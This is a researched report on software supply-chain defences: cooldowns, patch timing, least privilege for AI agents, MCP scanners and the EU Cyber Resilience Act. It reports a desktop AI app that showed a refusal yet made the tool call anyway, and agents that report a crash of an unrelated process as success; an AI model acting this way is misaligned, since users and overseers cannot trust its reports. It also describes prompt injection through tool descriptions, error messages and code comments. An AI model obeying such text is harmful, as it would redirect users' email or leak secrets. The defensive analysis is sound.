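An earlier analysis of ten attacks found that eight had lasted less than a week. *On dependency cooldowns* argues that this can't predict what happens once everyone waits to install new releases, because some of the people who would have noticed the malware will no longer install it. LiteLLM's March release partly supports this objection, since the public warning came from a user whose laptop froze. But PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new packages, and reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx. If everyone waited, discovery would probably slow down but not stop.

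*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that the registry itself hold every release in a queue and notify the maintainers. A maintainer whose account had been stolen would then learn of the malicious release before anyone could install it. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown doesn't identify malicious behaviour. Sonatype, which sells a product that inspects releases, still accepts a short delay as a fallback.

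Until recently, few projects delayed their updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April, 135 (9.2%) had adopted the cooldown, most often with a delay of seven days, and none had abandoned it completely. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker. Dependabot's later switch to a default delay will therefore probably increase use of the cooldown more than advice did. The study measured adoption and didn't test whether the cooldown prevented attacks.

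npm 12, released in July, also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), this includes the automatic compiling of some packages, so users of those packages have to approve the step. The change blocks malware that runs on installation but not malware that waits until a program uses the package. The malicious Mistral library on PyPI, for example, ran only when a program imported it.

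### Patch at once or wait?

A company that installs every release immediately will sometimes install malware, but always waiting will sometimes leave a known flaw unpatched. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by ReversingLabs, sees a "structural conflict" between patching fast and pinning versions tightly.

The malicious LiteLLM releases in March were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. Attacks on LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, fixed in version 1.83.7, began about 36 hours after the advisory reached GitHub's main database. We assume that the fixed version became available at the same time as the advisory and that a company updates as soon as its policy allows.

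| Update policy | Malicious release | SQL injection flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once | Installs the malware if it updates during those 2.5 hours | Fixed 36 hours before the first recorded attack |
| Wait three days | Avoids it | Open for 36 hours after the first attack |
| Wait seven days | Avoids it | Open for five and a half days after the first attack |
| Wait three days, but install security fixes at once | Avoids it | Fixed 36 hours before the first attack |

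The result depends on when the wait begins. LiteLLM published its own notice more than five days before the first attack. If the fix was available then, a company that waited three days would have installed it before the attack, but one that waited seven days would have been almost two days late.

The last policy does best in both cases, and Dependabot follows it by default. Renovate's three-day wait is optional, but according to PyPI, Renovate also lets security updates skip any wait by default. The policy works only if the tool can identify security fixes. When maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, the tool treats the fix as an ordinary update and waits. For urgent cases, PyPI shows how to lift the delay for a single installation of one exact version, which is safer than turning the delay off.

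Rushing a fix can also weaken the checks on it. LiteLLM had relaxed an approval rule to release fixes faster, and the attacker published malware through its pipeline that same week.

Czarniak offers a formula for deciding which fixes are urgent. It scores the flaw's severity, the importance of the machine and the threat from 0 to 100, then combines them with sample weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. For example, a flaw of severity 7.5 on an internet-facing gateway with customer data, where someone has published a demonstration of an attack, scores 75, 100 and 75, for a weighted total of 85. A flaw of severity 9.8 on an internal machine with no sensitive data, where an attack is only theoretical, scores 98, 25 and 25, for a weighted total of about 40. The gateway is therefore fixed first, despite its flaw's lower severity. The sample weights are illustrative and don't come from a test, and companies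 can choose their own.

### Limiting what connectors and agents can do

AI applications often ask the user to confirm each tool call. Li and Gao tested this and other protections in four desktop applications, using models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the four hid the details of a call by default. When a poisoned tool description changed the recipient of an email, the user saw only that the email had been sent. Users could also switch on automatic approval, which removed the confirmation step.

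Claude Desktop was the only application that examined the inputs to a call. It blocked some attacks, but sometimes displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. One attack used a poisoned description to try to misuse tools from other servers. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded in one of five attempts on Claude Desktop and in three or four of five on the other applications. When the instructions came in an error message instead, the attack succeeded in four of five attempts on Claude Desktop, about as often as on the others. Five attempts per combination are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a check that works against instructions in a description can fail when they arrive in an error message.

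Least privilege limits the damage an attack can do even if the model doesn't recognise it. If a connector's database account can only read one table, a hijacked model can't use it to delete anything. Czarniak recommends giving each agent its own identity and a short-lived token that works only for the repository and branch it is changing. LiteLLM's agent platform held a token with the organisation owner's full rights, which let the October attacker switch off the approval rules, something a token limited to opening pull requests would not have allowed.

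The study of AI agents in build pipelines by Wang, Hou and colleagues comes closest to measuring how well defences work. Restrictions, such as limits on who could start the agent, blocked 41% of the paths the researchers found from an outsider's text to an agent or script. They worked this out from the workflow files rather than by attacking the projects.

Narrow permissions take time to set up, so developers in a hurry choose an administrator's account. Narrow permissions also can't prevent misuse of an ability the agent needs; for example, an agent that has to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

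Agent skills need an additional protection because they can change after review. OpenClaw screens skills before publication, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that this screening can't detect. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated a script that needed another package but didn't specify a version. During the review, that package was harmless or didn't exist. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it the next time it ran. Pinning the version would have prevented this with almost no effort from the script's author.

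### How well scanners find flaws

Li and Gao's count of vulnerable MCP servers came from MCPInspect, a tool they built to check servers before users install them. They read the code of 41 flagged servers and confirmed flaws in 37, a precision of 90.24%, but did not attack the servers. Because the sample was small, the true precision could plausibly be between about 77% and 97%. All 41 servers came from a single registry.

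Li and Gao didn't test MCPInspect on a set of servers with known flaws, so the share of vulnerable servers it finds is unknown. It can't yet read tools that a program adds in a loop, and it doesn't check the error messages that worked so well in Li and Gao's own attacks. VIPER-MCP's developers ran such a test on two other scanners, which triggered flaws in well under half of the vulnerable servers. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

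Companies more often use general vulnerability scanners, which compare installed software with lists of known flaws. Expel checked whether the scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had entries for the most exploited flaws in ten AI products.

| Product | Flaws checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 6 | 100% |
| Ollama | 3 | 100% |
| LiteLLM | 3 | 78% (89% in Expel's text) |
| n8n | 3 | 78% |
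| Claude, Gradio, LangChain, OpenClaw | 3 each | 44% |
| Flowise | 3 | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 3 | 22% |

Each product has only nine possible entries, for three flaws and three scanners, so 22% means two of nine, and one more entry would raise it to 33%. LiteLLM's two figures also differ by one entry. Together, the percentages in the table imply that about 62 of 99 possible entries existed, or 63%. Without Langflow, the share falls to 54%.

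Actual coverage may be better, because Expel counted only one of Tenable's sets of checks and Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers. But an entry in a list doesn't guarantee that the scanner will find the software on a company's machines. A company that uses Flowise or Hugging Face libraries shouldn't rely on one scanner and should also follow the projects' own advisories.

Finding a flaw also helps only if someone fixes it. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the weakness in Trivy's workflows months before attackers used it.

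### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Czarniak warns that models can produce findings much faster than engineers can check them, and recommends reserving AI searches for important code where a test gives a clear answer. If an input is supposed to corrupt memory, the test is whether the program crashes. A missing permission check is harder to confirm, because the agent has to know who should have had access. Czarniak adds that an agent may crash an unrelated process and report this as a success.

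Some flaws in AI libraries are easier for an agent to confirm than others. An agent can easily confirm that a server ran its command, as VIPER-MCP did with sensors inside MCP servers. Langflow's failure to check who owned a workflow is harder to confirm, because the server ran exactly as its code specified. Google's threat group noted that models can still be good at spotting such mistakes.

Volunteer maintainers have even less time than a company's security team. When Wang, Hou and colleagues published their paper, maintainers had accepted or fixed fewer than a third of the unsafe workflows the team had formally reported. Fewer than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had become published CVEs when VulnCheck counted. Some of the rest may be duplicates or too minor for a CVE, but the gap suggests that handling reports has become a bigger bottleneck than finding flaws.

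False alarms add to maintainers' work. In Kraishan's hand-checked sample of scanner alarms about MCP servers, 44% were false. Reports that include a working test and a proposed fix should save time, but maintainers still have to check the fix. The agent that repaired LlamaIndex stopped the attack with a fix that also blocked harmless queries, which a test of the attack alone would not have revealed.

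Czarniak notes that attackers can target AI agents that review code by hiding instructions in code comments or dependencies, telling the agent to ignore a flaw or hand over secrets. The recommended defence is to treat the code as untrusted and run the agent in an isolated container with few permissions.

### What European law now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for an exploited flaw,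 or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident.

The duty also covers products that were already on the market. A manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September, but it must report exploitation it learns of later, even if the flaw is old.

Open-source software stewards, organisations that support open-source projects without selling them as products, must start reporting on 11 December 2027, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The Cyber Resilience Act's fines also appear to apply only from that date, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*, which found no official guidance on enforcement before then.

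Reporting can warn national response teams while other potential victims are still exposed, though it doesn't prevent the first attack. Reports go to the responsible national team and normally to ENISA, but the teams can delay sharing them in exceptional cases. For now, manufacturers have to enter each report by hand through a website. ENISA must publish its first report on trends by September 2028, 24 months after the start of the reporting duty.
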